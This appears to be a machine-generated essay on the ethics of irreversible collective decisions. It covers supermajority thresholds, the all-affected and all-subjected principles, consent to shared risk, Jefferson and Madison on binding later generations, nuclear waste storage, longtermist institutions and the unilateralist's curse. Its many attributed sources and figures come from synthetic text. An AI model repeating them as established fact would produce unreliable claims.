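Defenders of supermajorities usually claim that they stabilize institutions, encourage deliberation, build consensus and protect minorities (*What if the framers got something critical wrong?*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2023). Schwartzberg is sceptical because a supermajority favours the status quo, which may be unjust. In an interview with CMC Forum, she gave the example of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed amendment to the United States Constitution guaranteeing equality between the sexes, and said she thinks it would have been very beneficial.

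She also objects that supermajority rules conflict with the equality of voters, because under a two-thirds rule one vote against a proposal offsets two votes for it. The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of her book by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, concludes that such rules should be suspect in a society committed to the equal political dignity of voters.

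One response draws on a 1952 theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. He showed that in a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that ignores who cast each vote, treats both options alike and responds to every change of mind. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that a supermajority rule still ignores who cast each vote, because swapping two people's ballots would not change the result. It fails only the condition that both options be treated alike. This answers part of Schwartzberg's complaint, but if people know in advance who benefits from the status quo, they also know whose votes will count for more.

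The main issue for irreversible decisions is whether the two options deserve equal treatment. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, argue that they do not when one option ends the matter and the other leaves it open. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Nigel Farage, a leading supporter of leaving, said a 52–48 vote to remain would be "unfinished business by a long way". A narrow vote to leave was much harder to reopen.

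In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, a large electorate votes repeatedly until it chooses to leave. A voter who expects others to choose leaving soon has little reason to think about the long run, because her vote would not change it, so she votes for whatever benefits her now. If everyone reasons this way, the electorate leaves quickly, even when staying would be best for society. Requiring a large enough supermajority prevents this. Moldovanu and Rosar found that a threshold set too low can do much more harm than one set too high, because when leaving is better in the long run, some people who would lose at first will vote for it anyway.

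This is a good reply to Schwartzberg as long as a refusal leaves the choice open. When refusing is the irreversible option, as with a proposal to save the last breeding pair of a species, requiring a supermajority to act would make the irreversible outcome more likely. The argument supports a higher threshold for whichever option people cannot undo, which is sometimes the status quo.

Schwartzberg would rather slow a decision down than require a larger majority. For constitutional amendments, she favours two majority votes in the legislature, with a delay between them, followed by ratification. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this also favours the status quo, which she accepts is sometimes justified. Still, a delayed second vote gives people time to learn without letting a fixed minority block a proposal forever.

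Moldovanu and Rosar also recommend requiring two consecutive majorities to leave, and find that two simple majorities often work better than two supermajorities, which can delay a worthwhile change for too long. They propose another rule that would repeat the vote until either side wins by a set margin. That would reduce the delay, but it would also let a large enough majority rule out an option permanently, which is hard to justify if new evidence could still change people's minds.

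### Thresholds for amendments and secession

In practice, the size of the majority a decision needs does not depend closely on whether the decision can be reversed. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, although later generations can repeal an amendment, as Americans did with Prohibition in 1933. Repeal has to meet the same high threshold, which makes amendments hard to reverse. Requiring a supermajority to release a self-spreading organism would not have this drawback, because no later vote could recall the organism.

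Secession is closer to an irreversible technology decision, yet it has often required only a simple majority. Moldovanu and Rosar note that this was the rule in the referendums in Quebec in 1995, Scotland in 2014 and Britain in 2016, and that 51.9 percent of voters chose to leave the European Union. Montenegro required 55 percent for independence in 2006, and the vote in favor exceeded that threshold by about half a percentage point.

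The Canadian province of Alberta voted in October 2026 on whether to start a process that could lead to a binding referendum on separation. KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) gives unofficial results of about 75 percent for remaining in Canada and 25 percent for beginning the process. If the result had gone the other way, Albertans would still have had another vote before leaving. AM800 CKLW's *'I will honour this mandate'* (2026) reports that Premier Danielle Smith promised not to hold another referendum on the question while she is in office. A later premier could still hold one, so even a three-to-one vote to remain did not settle the question permanently.

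Some rules also require agreement across regions. In 2021, 61.7 percent of Alberta's voters supported removing equalization, a federal programme that redistributes money among provinces, from Canada's constitution. iHeartRadio's *Alberta barely rejects permanent daylight time; majority supports ending equalization* explained that the change would need the approval of both houses of Parliament and of at least seven provincial legislatures representing half the population. Britain's referendum on EU membership had no regional requirement, so Scotland and Northern Ireland had to leave even though they voted clearly to remain. A national supermajority might not have protected them either, because the rest of a country can outvote a small region at almost any threshold short of unanimity.

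## Who counts as affected, and whether they can consent

A vote can settle a question only after someone has decided who may vote. People can't decide that by voting, because they would first have to agree on who may take part in that earlier vote. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A Unionist may want a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist regards both boundaries as arbitrary. Both may be committed democrats, but no referendum could resolve their disagreement.

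One response is to accept whatever political communities history has produced. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) objects in *Democratically Binding* that, on this view, campaigners for women's or working-class suffrage could not have appealed to democracy, because democratic theory would not address who belongs to the community.

The most discussed alternative is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Justinian's code of Roman law and illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas dims sunlight on his own initiative. They ask whether people in countries that lose from the project should have any say, even if the American public supported him. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought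 it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but that it might have absurd implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them.

### Goodin's argument for a worldwide electorate

Goodin argued in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, that the principle does lead to something like this. The first difficulty is that if only people whom the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can list the voters until they know the result, and the result depends on who votes. Suppose a government will test an engineered insect near one of two towns, Easton or Weston, and only the town it chooses will feel any effect. If Easton's residents vote, they will choose Weston, and the wrong people will have voted. The same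 happens in reverse if Weston's residents vote.

If both towns should vote because either might host the test, the same reasoning applies to people affected by options that were left off the list. Whoever picked those two towns could have picked a third or spent the money on a hospital. As Lagerspetz (2015) points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a dollar or an hour that serves one purpose could always have served another, so almost anyone might have gained or lost. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. In a passage Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin accepted that this means, at least in principle, giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

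Goodin sees no harm in including people who have nothing at stake, because if everyone votes purely on their interests, those people will vote at random and make no difference to the result. Lagerspetz replies with a case in which a decision affects 1,000 people but 1,000,000 others can also vote. Even random votes rarely cancel exactly. If the million vote by tossing coins, the gap between their yes and no votes has a standard deviation of 1,000, so the 1,000 affected people would lose about 16 percent of the time even if they all voted the same way. Lagerspetz's main objection is that outsiders do not vote at random, because they have prejudices, trivial interests and opinions about how other people should live. The thousand will lose if just 50.1 percent of the million vote against them.

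Lagerspetz also argues that Goodin's reading defeats the purpose of the principle, which was to draw boundaries between electorates, because a worldwide electorate has no boundaries. If a worldwide vote is impractical, a national vote is not necessarily the next best option, since the reasons against a worldwide vote may also count against a national one.

This objection matters less for technologies with very wide effects. Particles in the stratosphere would affect everyone, and a gene drive could affect people wherever the species lives, which we can see without imagining alternative agendas. A narrower version of the principle, which Lagerspetz also formulates, is enough for these cases. It gives competent adults an equal right to take part if and only if a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly.

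But someone still has to judge what is likely. Scientists who expect an engineered insect to die out within fifty kilometres would give far fewer people a vote than those who expect it to cross a continent, so a disagreement about the danger leads to one about who may vote. It would be safest to include everyone at risk under any credible forecast, along with people whom a refusal would harm.

Giving everyone an equal vote may also seem unfair when one person could lose her life and another only a view. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much a decision affects her. They also consider a proposal from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Officials would not have to measure anyone's stake, but someone who had already used most of her votes when a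 dangerous release came up would have few left to oppose it.

### People who must obey the law

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which only people subject to a government's authority need a vote on what it does. Lagerspetz finds it in the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature too. On this view, a government owes the people it can punish for disobedience a justification that it does not owe to everyone whose life it changes.

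Suppose a country licenses the release of gene-drive mosquitoes to stop malaria, and the mosquitoes will fly across a river into a neighbouring country. Under the all-affected principle, the people across the river should have a say. Under the all-subjected principle, they have no claim to one, because the licence does not order them to do anything. Citizens in the releasing country's mountain towns do have a claim, because they must obey its laws, even if the mosquitoes could never survive there.

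A defender of the all-subjected principle can reply that the neighbours have their own government, which can object, negotiate or seek a treaty. This is a reasonable answer if that government is strong enough to get a hearing and has enough warning. If it learns of the release afterwards, it can protest but cannot recall the mosquitoes. The defender could also say that the neighbours are in effect subject to the release, since they must live with it and cannot repeal it, but "subject to" would then mean much the same as "affected by". The all-subjected principle is most plausible when governments control people's lives mainly through laws, but a spreading organism can change people's lives without any law that applies to them.

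Neighbours could have some influence without having a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak in public deliberations and laws that require decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. These measures are easier to grant than votes, though they are also easier to ignore. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that communities should have a right to help govern AI, and warn that participation becomes tokenistic when the people invited have no real power. In the mosquito case, a hearing would do the neighbours little good unless it could at least delay the release, and it would do nothing for people not yet born, because they can't attend.

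### Consent to risk

Someone who can vote on a decision may still be outvoted, but if her consent is required, she can refuse. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Requiring consent is workable in medicine partly because a medical procedure typically involves only one patient, as Asveld (2006) notes in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*. One patient can refuse an operation without preventing others from having it.

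Nobody can keep engineered mosquitoes out of the gardens of people who refuse them, so if a release required everyone's consent, one refusal would stop it for the whole town. If each resident independently had a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, a town of 1,000 would agree unanimously about 37 percent of the time, and a town of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts. Residents would also have an incentive to hold out for payment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that a rule of actual consent would let anyone forbid other people to drive in her town or heat their houses with coal, leaving "a society of stalemates".

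Medical consent also transfers badly to a shared environment for other reasons. A doctor knows who her patient is, but nobody can list everyone a spreading organism will reach. A request for consent also presents people with a finished proposal, when they might have preferred bed nets or a vaccine if asked earlier. Individual consent is still practical for people such as the technicians who handle the insects, since each can turn down the job without stopping the project.

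Representatives can avoid the holdout problem by agreeing on behalf of a group. Free, prior and informed consent, a standard for Indigenous peoples and local communities, similarly involves the agreement of a whole community. But a representative may accept a danger to a few constituents because many others will benefit. Lagerspetz argues that being represented counts as participation only when people can authorize their representatives, so the releasing country's parliament cannot consent for the people across the river.

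Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it, so nobody could hold out for a private advantage. Hansson objects that these people might still follow different rules for dealing with risk. Someone who cares about the average result may accept a small chance of disaster for a large benefit, while someone who cares only about the worst result will not. Hypothetical consent also does not amount to authorization, because nobody has actually agreed.

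Hansson's own proposal is a fair exchange of risks. He starts with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. If only a greater benefit to the person at risk could override this right, nearly all driving would have to stop, since people gain nothing from most strangers' journeys. But they can drive too, and for each person the benefits of a system in which everyone may drive can outweigh the risks.

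People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another, whose neighbours use the products of the first. Hansson adds a fairness condition, because such a system could give one class most of the benefits and leave another with dangerous work and a life barely better than life outside society. In his final version, nobody should face a risk imposed by others unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

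With driving, the exchange happens more or less automatically because most people make many journeys. An irreversible release may happen only once, so the people who lose from it may get nothing in return unless someone arranges it.

### A release that helps a million people and endangers a thousand

Suppose a release would lower the yearly risk of death for 1,000,000 people from 5 to 2 in 10,000, and raise it for 1,000 others from 1 to 4 in 10,000. Multiplying each risk by the number of people gives the expected deaths per year:

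| Group | Risk before | Risk after | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Everyone | About 5 in 10,000 | About 2 in 10,000 | 500.1 | 200.4 |

Someone who adds up the deaths will favour the release, because it prevents 299.7 a year. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls this reasoning the collectivist principle, under which a benefit to anyone can justify exposing a person to risk. Under the individualist principle it also describes, only a greater benefit to that person can justify the risk. The thousand get no such benefit, so the individualist principle rules out the release. If each of them had a veto, a single refusal would block the release, and about 300 more people would die each year.

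If everyone votes for their own safety, the release wins with 99.9 percent of the vote, so even a very high threshold would not protect the thousand. The result would be the same if the thousand lived abroad and had no vote. Requiring a separate majority in each group would protect them, but it would let about 500 people stop a release that would save nearly 300 lives a year.

Hypothetical consent favours the release. Someone who did not know which group she belonged to would see her risk fall from about 5 in 10,000 to about 2. Someone who cared only about the worst position would also agree, because the highest risk anyone faces would fall from 5 in 10,000 to 4. If the release raised the thousand's risk to 6 in 10,000, the first person would still agree but the second would not, because the highest risk would then be greater than before.

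Contractualists reach a less definite answer. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is permissible only if principles that no one could reasonably reject would justify it. Zameska (2025) explains in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that this means comparing the strength of individuals' reasons without adding them together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* distinguishes two main ways of applying the theory to risk, *ex ante* and *ex post*.

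*Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will die. If the release goes ahead, each of the thousand can complain that it adds 3 in 10,000 to her risk. If it does not, each of the million can complain of missing an equal reduction, so the complaints are equally strong. Breaking the tie by the number of people on each side would favour the release. The thousand could reply that the government would be imposing a new risk on them but only failing to remove an existing one from the million. If imposing a risk is worse, the thousand have the stronger complaint.

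A small change in the numbers makes *ex ante* contractualism harder to accept. If the release raised the thousand's risk to 5 in 10,000, each of them would have a complaint of 4 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for each of the million. On this view, the release would then be wrong even though it prevented a net 299.6 deaths a year, and would still be wrong if it helped a billion people instead of a million.

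*Ex post* contractualists look at what will actually happen to people, whoever they turn out to be. Without the release, some of the million will almost certainly die whom it would have saved. With the release, there is about a 74 percent chance that it will kill none of the thousand in a given year. If a complaint counts for less when it is unlikely that anyone will have it, the theory favours the release. If it doesn't, a death on one side counts the same as a death on the other, and the theory again needs a way to break the tie.

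Hansson gives an example that counts against deciding by total expected deaths. After a gas leak in a factory, managers can either send in a repairman who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. Sending him means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to sacrifice him. But the repairman would face 900 times as much risk as any neighbour, whereas the technology release changes everyone's risk by the same amount. Someone could therefore refuse to send the repairman and still favour the technology release.

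*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a middle position, partial aggregation, which holds that many somewhat less serious harms can together outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. Both groups in this case face a risk of death, so it can matter that the million are the larger group. If the release only spared the million some itchy bites, a supporter of partial aggregation might reject it however many people benefited. It is hard to decide whether a 3 in 10,000 chance of death is itself a serious harm or a minor one, and Francis argues that the most popular *ex ante* and *ex post* answers are both wrong.

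The case for the release is stronger if the thousand get something in return. If each of the million paid 10 dollars a year, each of the thousand could receive 10,000 dollars a year. The money could also go towards medical care or protective measures that bring their risk down towards 1 in 10,000. Some of the thousand might still refuse, and no payment can compensate someone who has died, but the thousand would no longer bear all the additional risk while others got all the benefit.

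Even people who accepted such a bargain could not back out later. A patient can usually stop a treatment that goes badly, but the thousand could not withdraw from the release if their risk turned out to be 40 in 10,000 instead of 4. A later government could also stop the payments while the organism continued to spread. The thousand would therefore have good reason to demand that the money be in an independent fund before the release.

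## Whether the living may bind later generations

People not yet born cannot vote on a release, refuse it or hold out for a compensation fund, though some of them may live with its effects longer than anyone who could. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued that one generation has no right to bind another, and he thought nobody in Europe or America had raised the question before. He made the argument in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written on 6 September 1789 to an ally in the first United States Congress.

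Jefferson began with a principle he considered self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces, traditionally without damaging it. He argued that if a man could pledge his land for debts that outlived him, he could spend several generations' income in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of nations. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that the premise was already a cliché, because writers on natural law had insisted on it for more than a century.

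Jefferson worked out how long a decision could last by first imagining a generation that came of age together at 21 and died together at 55. At 21 its members could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he let a decision stand until half the adults alive when it was made had died. He used a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon to calculate that a society with that many births a year would have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years. No debt could validly run for longer, and every law and constitution would expire then. Enforcing a law after that was "an act of force and not of right". The limit would be longer today. In a stable population where everyone died at 80, half of those over 21 would be dead after about 30 years.

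Jefferson argued that letting later generations repeal laws they dislike is not as good as having the laws expire. He reasoned that representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures and bribery corrupts them, so a majority may be unable to remove a law it would never have renewed.

Even under his limit, some people would be bound by laws they had not agreed to. By his own figures, 10,675 people came of age each year, so ten years after a law passed, well over a quarter of adults would have been too young to have a say in it.

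Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living inherit improvements as well as land and owe something for them. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invader, benefit later generations as well as the one that borrows. Others mainly benefit later generations, and Madison thought the existing debt of the United States was perhaps one of these. In either case, 19 years may be too short a time to repay the money. He proposed that the debts the dead leave to the living should not exceed the benefits they leave them.

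Madison's objections to expiring laws were more practical. Property rights would lapse unless legislators renewed them in time, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work for distant rewards. A constitution that kept expiring would never gain the respect that comes with age, and the country might be left without a government. He preferred to assume that people tacitly assent to existing laws unless they show otherwise. Yet he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens", and wished Congress would keep it in mind.

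The Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke put the case for inheritance more strongly in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He described society as a partnership among the living, the dead and those yet to be born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. *A Partnership for the Ages* (2022) defends a version of this idea that includes duties to leave the world a decent place and to respect the legacy of the past.

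Burke and Jefferson disagreed about whether old laws deserve obedience, but their views on damaging what later generations inherit were closer. Burke compared the living to tenants for life, who may not ruin the estate. Monticello's *Generational Debt* interprets Jefferson's principle as giving the living a right only to what they can fairly use in their lifetimes.

### Laws, entrenched rules and physical changes

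Suppose a parliament in 2030 wants engineered mosquitoes to still be suppressing malaria in 2100. It could pass a law funding yearly releases of sterile insects, which a simple majority could repeal at any time. It could write the programme into the constitution and require a 90 percent vote to remove it, which would let 11 percent of members keep it going. Or it could release a mosquito that spreads its own genes indefinitely, and then even a unanimous vote in 2100 would not bring back the old mosquitoes.

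Jefferson's complaint about repeal applies weakly to the funding law, strongly to the constitutional rule and most strongly to the self-spreading mosquito. His remedy, an expiry date, works only for the first two. Parliament can write one into a statute or a constitution, but a self-sustaining mosquito population does not die out when most of the people who released it have died. Anyone who accepts his argument must therefore favour restraining the living before they release the mosquitoes.

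Madison's defences of old laws also apply poorly to the mosquito. One is that stable laws let people plan, but an organism that keeps evolving may make planning harder. Another is that people assent to old laws by not objecting, but silence is evidence of assent only if objecting could make a difference.

A defender of the release can reply that releasing a mosquito does not command later generations to do anything. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe an argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman that present governments cannot rule future people, because future people can repeal or modify present laws. That reason does not apply to the mosquito, which later people cannot repeal, though Beckman could still deny that living with an insect amounts to being ruled. Schmidt and Barrett also describe republican theorists who think one generation dominates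 another just by having uncontrolled power over its life. On this view the release is clearly domination, but so is nearly everything else a generation does to its successors. Domination alone therefore can't show which releases are wrong.

Jefferson's argument has a similar problem if it forbids every lasting physical change. People who drained marshes and built cities also bound their successors, who are mostly glad of it. Madison's rule that burdens should not exceed benefits is more useful here, although it is hard to apply to risks. Suppose a release gives each later generation a benefit of 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 500. Each gains 5 on average, which would satisfy the rule, but an unlucky generation would lose fifty times the benefit without having had a chance to refuse the risk.

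### People who would not otherwise exist

Madison's rule also assumes that later people could have been better or worse off than they are. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this is often untrue. A child conceived a month later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been someone else. So a decision that changes where people live and whom they meet will, after a few generations, change who exists. This makes it hard to say that the decision harmed those later people, a difficulty called the non-identity problem.

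Suppose releasing the self-spreading mosquito rids a valley of malaria, and families move in. Amina is born there in 2100, to parents whose grandparents met because of the move. By then the fish that fed on mosquito larvae have died out, and she is poorer than the people who would have lived in the valley without the release. Her life is still well worth living. If parliament had refused the release, she would never have been born, so it is hard to see how the release made her worse off.

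The problem does not arise for children already born in 2030, who would have existed either way and can complain of harm in the ordinary sense. Schmidt and Barrett mention two replies for people like Amina. The first, which many political philosophers accept, is that we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some minimum standard of living, or in conditions that will violate their rights. This would help Amina if the lost fishery left her destitute, but not if it only left her poorer. The second is that we owe the duty to whoever lives in the valley in 2100, much as a city can have duties to its next mayor before anyone knows who that will be. On this account, the release can wrong the valley's future residents even though these particular people exist because of it.

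Parfit suggested a principle that does not require a victim. When the same number of people would live in either case, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This gives parliament a reason to refuse the release, but it does not imply that Amina has been wronged.

Amina may have a separate complaint about authority, because parliament made a choice about her valley in 2030 that her own parliament cannot reverse. Like the complaint of a patient treated against her will, this one need not depend on her being worse off. Her complaint is weaker than the patient's, because in 2030 she had no wishes to override. It is best understood as a complaint on behalf of whoever lives in the valley in 2100, since they will have less control over it than people had in 2030.

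### Whether successors would approve

People who favour an irreversible step can argue that it will make later generations richer or safer, and that those generations will be glad someone took it. This is sometimes plainly right. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and almost nobody wishes the choice had been left to us. Keeping an option open has little value if hardly anyone would ever want to use it.

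But the prediction that later generations will approve usually comes from people who want to act now. Later approval is also weak evidence that the decision was right, since people who grow up with a technology get used to it, and some, like Amina, owe their lives to it. She could sincerely say she is glad the release happened and still agree that it was a mistake.

Greater wealth also helps later generations with only some burdens. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century and can more easily pay to clean up a polluted river, but no amount of money would let them recall a self-spreading mosquito. The claim that they would approve is therefore most convincing when nearly anyone would want the benefit, such as freedom from a disease, and when they could repair the possible losses. It is much less convincing when it depends on their sharing our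 values. Schmidt and Barrett argue that people who are unsure which values are correct should be cautious about locking any in for a long time.

### Nuclear waste that later people can retrieve

Preserving options for later generations can also burden them. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and since it already exists, the living can choose only how to hand it on. Finland has dug a repository more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, and the repository should need no care once it is sealed. The Netherlands stores its waste above ground for at least a century while a fund grows to pay for burying it.

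If the waste is retrievable, later people can replace a failing container, move the waste out of unsuitable rock or reuse the fuel. They must also guard the waste and maintain the buildings, and a war or the collapse of the state could leave it exposed. The Dutch fund passes on money along with the work, much as Madison's rule requires, but the amount is uncertain. One euro grows to about seven in a century if the return is 2 percent above inflation, but if the return only matches inflation, its value stays the same and the people of the next century must make up the shortfall.

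Burying waste does not always spare later generations the work of dealing with it. Between 1967 and 1978, West German operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste in the Asse salt mine without planning to retrieve them. Water has been seeping in, and in 2013 the German parliament decided that the drums should be removed if this could be done safely, a project expected to cost billions of euros. The burial was reversible, but people who had no part in it will pay for much of the retrieval.

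French law requires a deep repository for radioactive waste to remain reversible for at least a hundred years. Several generations can therefore observe how the rock behaves before anyone closes the repository permanently, but people living in the year 5000 will still have to accept what those generations decided.

Closing an open waste store is much cheaper than reopening a sealed one, which favours keeping the waste retrievable while there is still something to learn. The argument for sealing it is that governments may stop looking after it. Someone who expects stable institutions for 300 years can reasonably want a longer open period than someone who expects a war within 50.

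### Entrenching institutions for the long term

Governments may neglect their successors, and one answer is to build institutions that make this less likely. Schmidt and Barrett defend "institutional longtermism", the view that when people evaluate institutions, they should often give significant weight to the expected effects on the distant future. They argue that institutions matter so much partly because institutions tend to persist, as the United States Constitution has.

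They suggest making institutions better at experimenting and learning, rather than impossible to abolish, and warn that a government in a perpetual state of emergency could lock in bad values. They also acknowledge that long-term policies may lack legitimacy if citizens do not support them. They observe that few theorists think a state can gain the right to rule by doing enough good, which counts against the possible reply that enormous stakes make a government's action legitimate.

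Gregory and Maheshwari, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, object to institutional longtermism. They infer that its institutions would need to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, give authority to experts, be insulated from voters and put future people's interests above those of the living, because otherwise a government could cut a pandemic programme in the next recession. In one of their examples, a constitution requires a 90 percent majority to change AI safety rules adopted in 2025. If most citizens disagree with the rules in 2075, they will still have to live with them. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that the rules might be right and even worth their drawbacks, but deny that the arrangement would be democratic.

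Their objection to the 90 percent rule is strong, but longtermists probably don't need such a rule. A commenter on the post replied that longtermists might want these features but don't need them, since a policy that an ordinary majority can repeal may still do a lot of good. The commenter added that future people will probably know more about how to improve the long term, which gives longtermists a reason to leave decisions to them.

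The objection also counts against irreversible releases that an ordinary majority approves. If it is undemocratic to require the citizens of 2075 to reach 90 percent support before changing a rule, it is worse to release something they could not recall even if they all agreed. A ban on such releases avoids both problems if a later majority can lift it. But the present majority can lift it too, perhaps a year after passing it. The delay between two votes that Schwartzberg favours for constitutional amendments would give some protection. Such a delay would be less effective against lock-in through AI if the systems made later votes ineffective.

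### Representing the unborn

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill suggest ways to align governments' incentives with the interests of future generations. One possibility is to appoint living people as proxies for the unborn. Giving these proxies votes in proportion to the number of people they represent would be unworkable, because they would win every vote. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth, or more than 10,000 for each person alive today.

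Governments have tried weaker arrangements. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his five-year term ended. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions.

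In each case living politicians authorized the proxy and could abolish the office. The unborn can do neither, so a proxy does not have their consent to anything. If one proxy supports the mosquito release because it would end malaria and another opposes it because it might destroy a fishery, no future resident can correct either of them. The non-identity problem adds another difficulty, because Amina would exist only if the release went ahead, while other people would exist only if it did not. A proxy who tried to represent particular individuals would have to choose between them, so it makes more sense to represent whoever will live in the valley.

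Living people can still authorize a proxy on their own behalf, as a check on their own short-sightedness. Schmidt and Barrett describe a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter that offers some evidence that they would. Most legal professionals and laypeople in the survey thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. That would justify letting a proxy demand evidence, publish objections or delay a vote, since parliament could still decide either way. A permanent veto is harder to justify, because the proxy could then block a malaria programme for generations in the name of people who might have wanted it.

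## When any one actor can go ahead alone

Votes and vetoes can prevent a step only if everyone able to take it accepts the result. Suppose five governments could each release a self-spreading mosquito. Four may decide against it, but the mosquito will still spread if the fifth releases it. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, on their own judgment, the step will be taken too often.

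They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions. If companies bid for an oil field and their estimates of its value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and may pay too much. In the same way, the government that releases the mosquito will be the one most optimistic about it.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a step has a true value *V* for the common good, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of *N* actors sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. The errors are independent, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. An actor correctly rejects a harmful step if the error is below −*V*. All *N* actors reject it with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

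*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One actor alone would take the harmful step 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody takes it is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten. The risk rises even though no actor is selfish or biased towards acting, because the most optimistic estimate tends to be higher when there are more estimates.

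Each actor is less likely to misjudge a more harmful step, but the chance that at least one of them does can still be high if there are enough actors. If *V* is −2, the chance that someone acts is 11 percent with five actors and 90 percent with a hundred.

The curse also affects reversible steps, but the harm may be limited to wasted effort or a back-and-forth between actors who disagree. With an irreversible step, a single mistake is permanent, and the actors have many chances to make it. If five actors reconsidered the same harmful step every year, and their errors were independent across actors and years, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one of them took it within five years.

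### The opposite problem with vetoes

When everyone must agree, one overly pessimistic actor can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may be honest mistakes about what serves the common good.

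The table compares four rules for five actors, using the same errors as before:

| Rule | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Buchanan and Tullock worried that people would use a veto to bargain for a larger share of the gains. Here nobody is bargaining, but a good step still fails more than half the time. With twenty veto holders, it would fail 97 percent of the time.

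The best rule again depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose a step is as likely to be good as bad and each actor is right 84 percent of the time, as in the table. Requiring a simple majority is best if the possible loss is less than about 5 times the possible gain, requiring four votes is best if it is between about 5 and 150 times, and requiring unanimity is worthwhile only if it is higher.

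Vetoes do less damage if supporters can try again. If the five reconsidered a good step every year and their errors were independent each time, they would have a 94 percent chance of all approving it within five years, although the delay could do harm.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which well-meaning people who could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

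Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five in the example averaged their estimates and acted only if the average was positive, they would take the harmful step about 1 percent of the time. But actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after hearing the same evidence. Discussion can also be dangerous. Scientists who discovered how to make HIV spread through the air could not consult widely about whether to publish without revealing the discovery.

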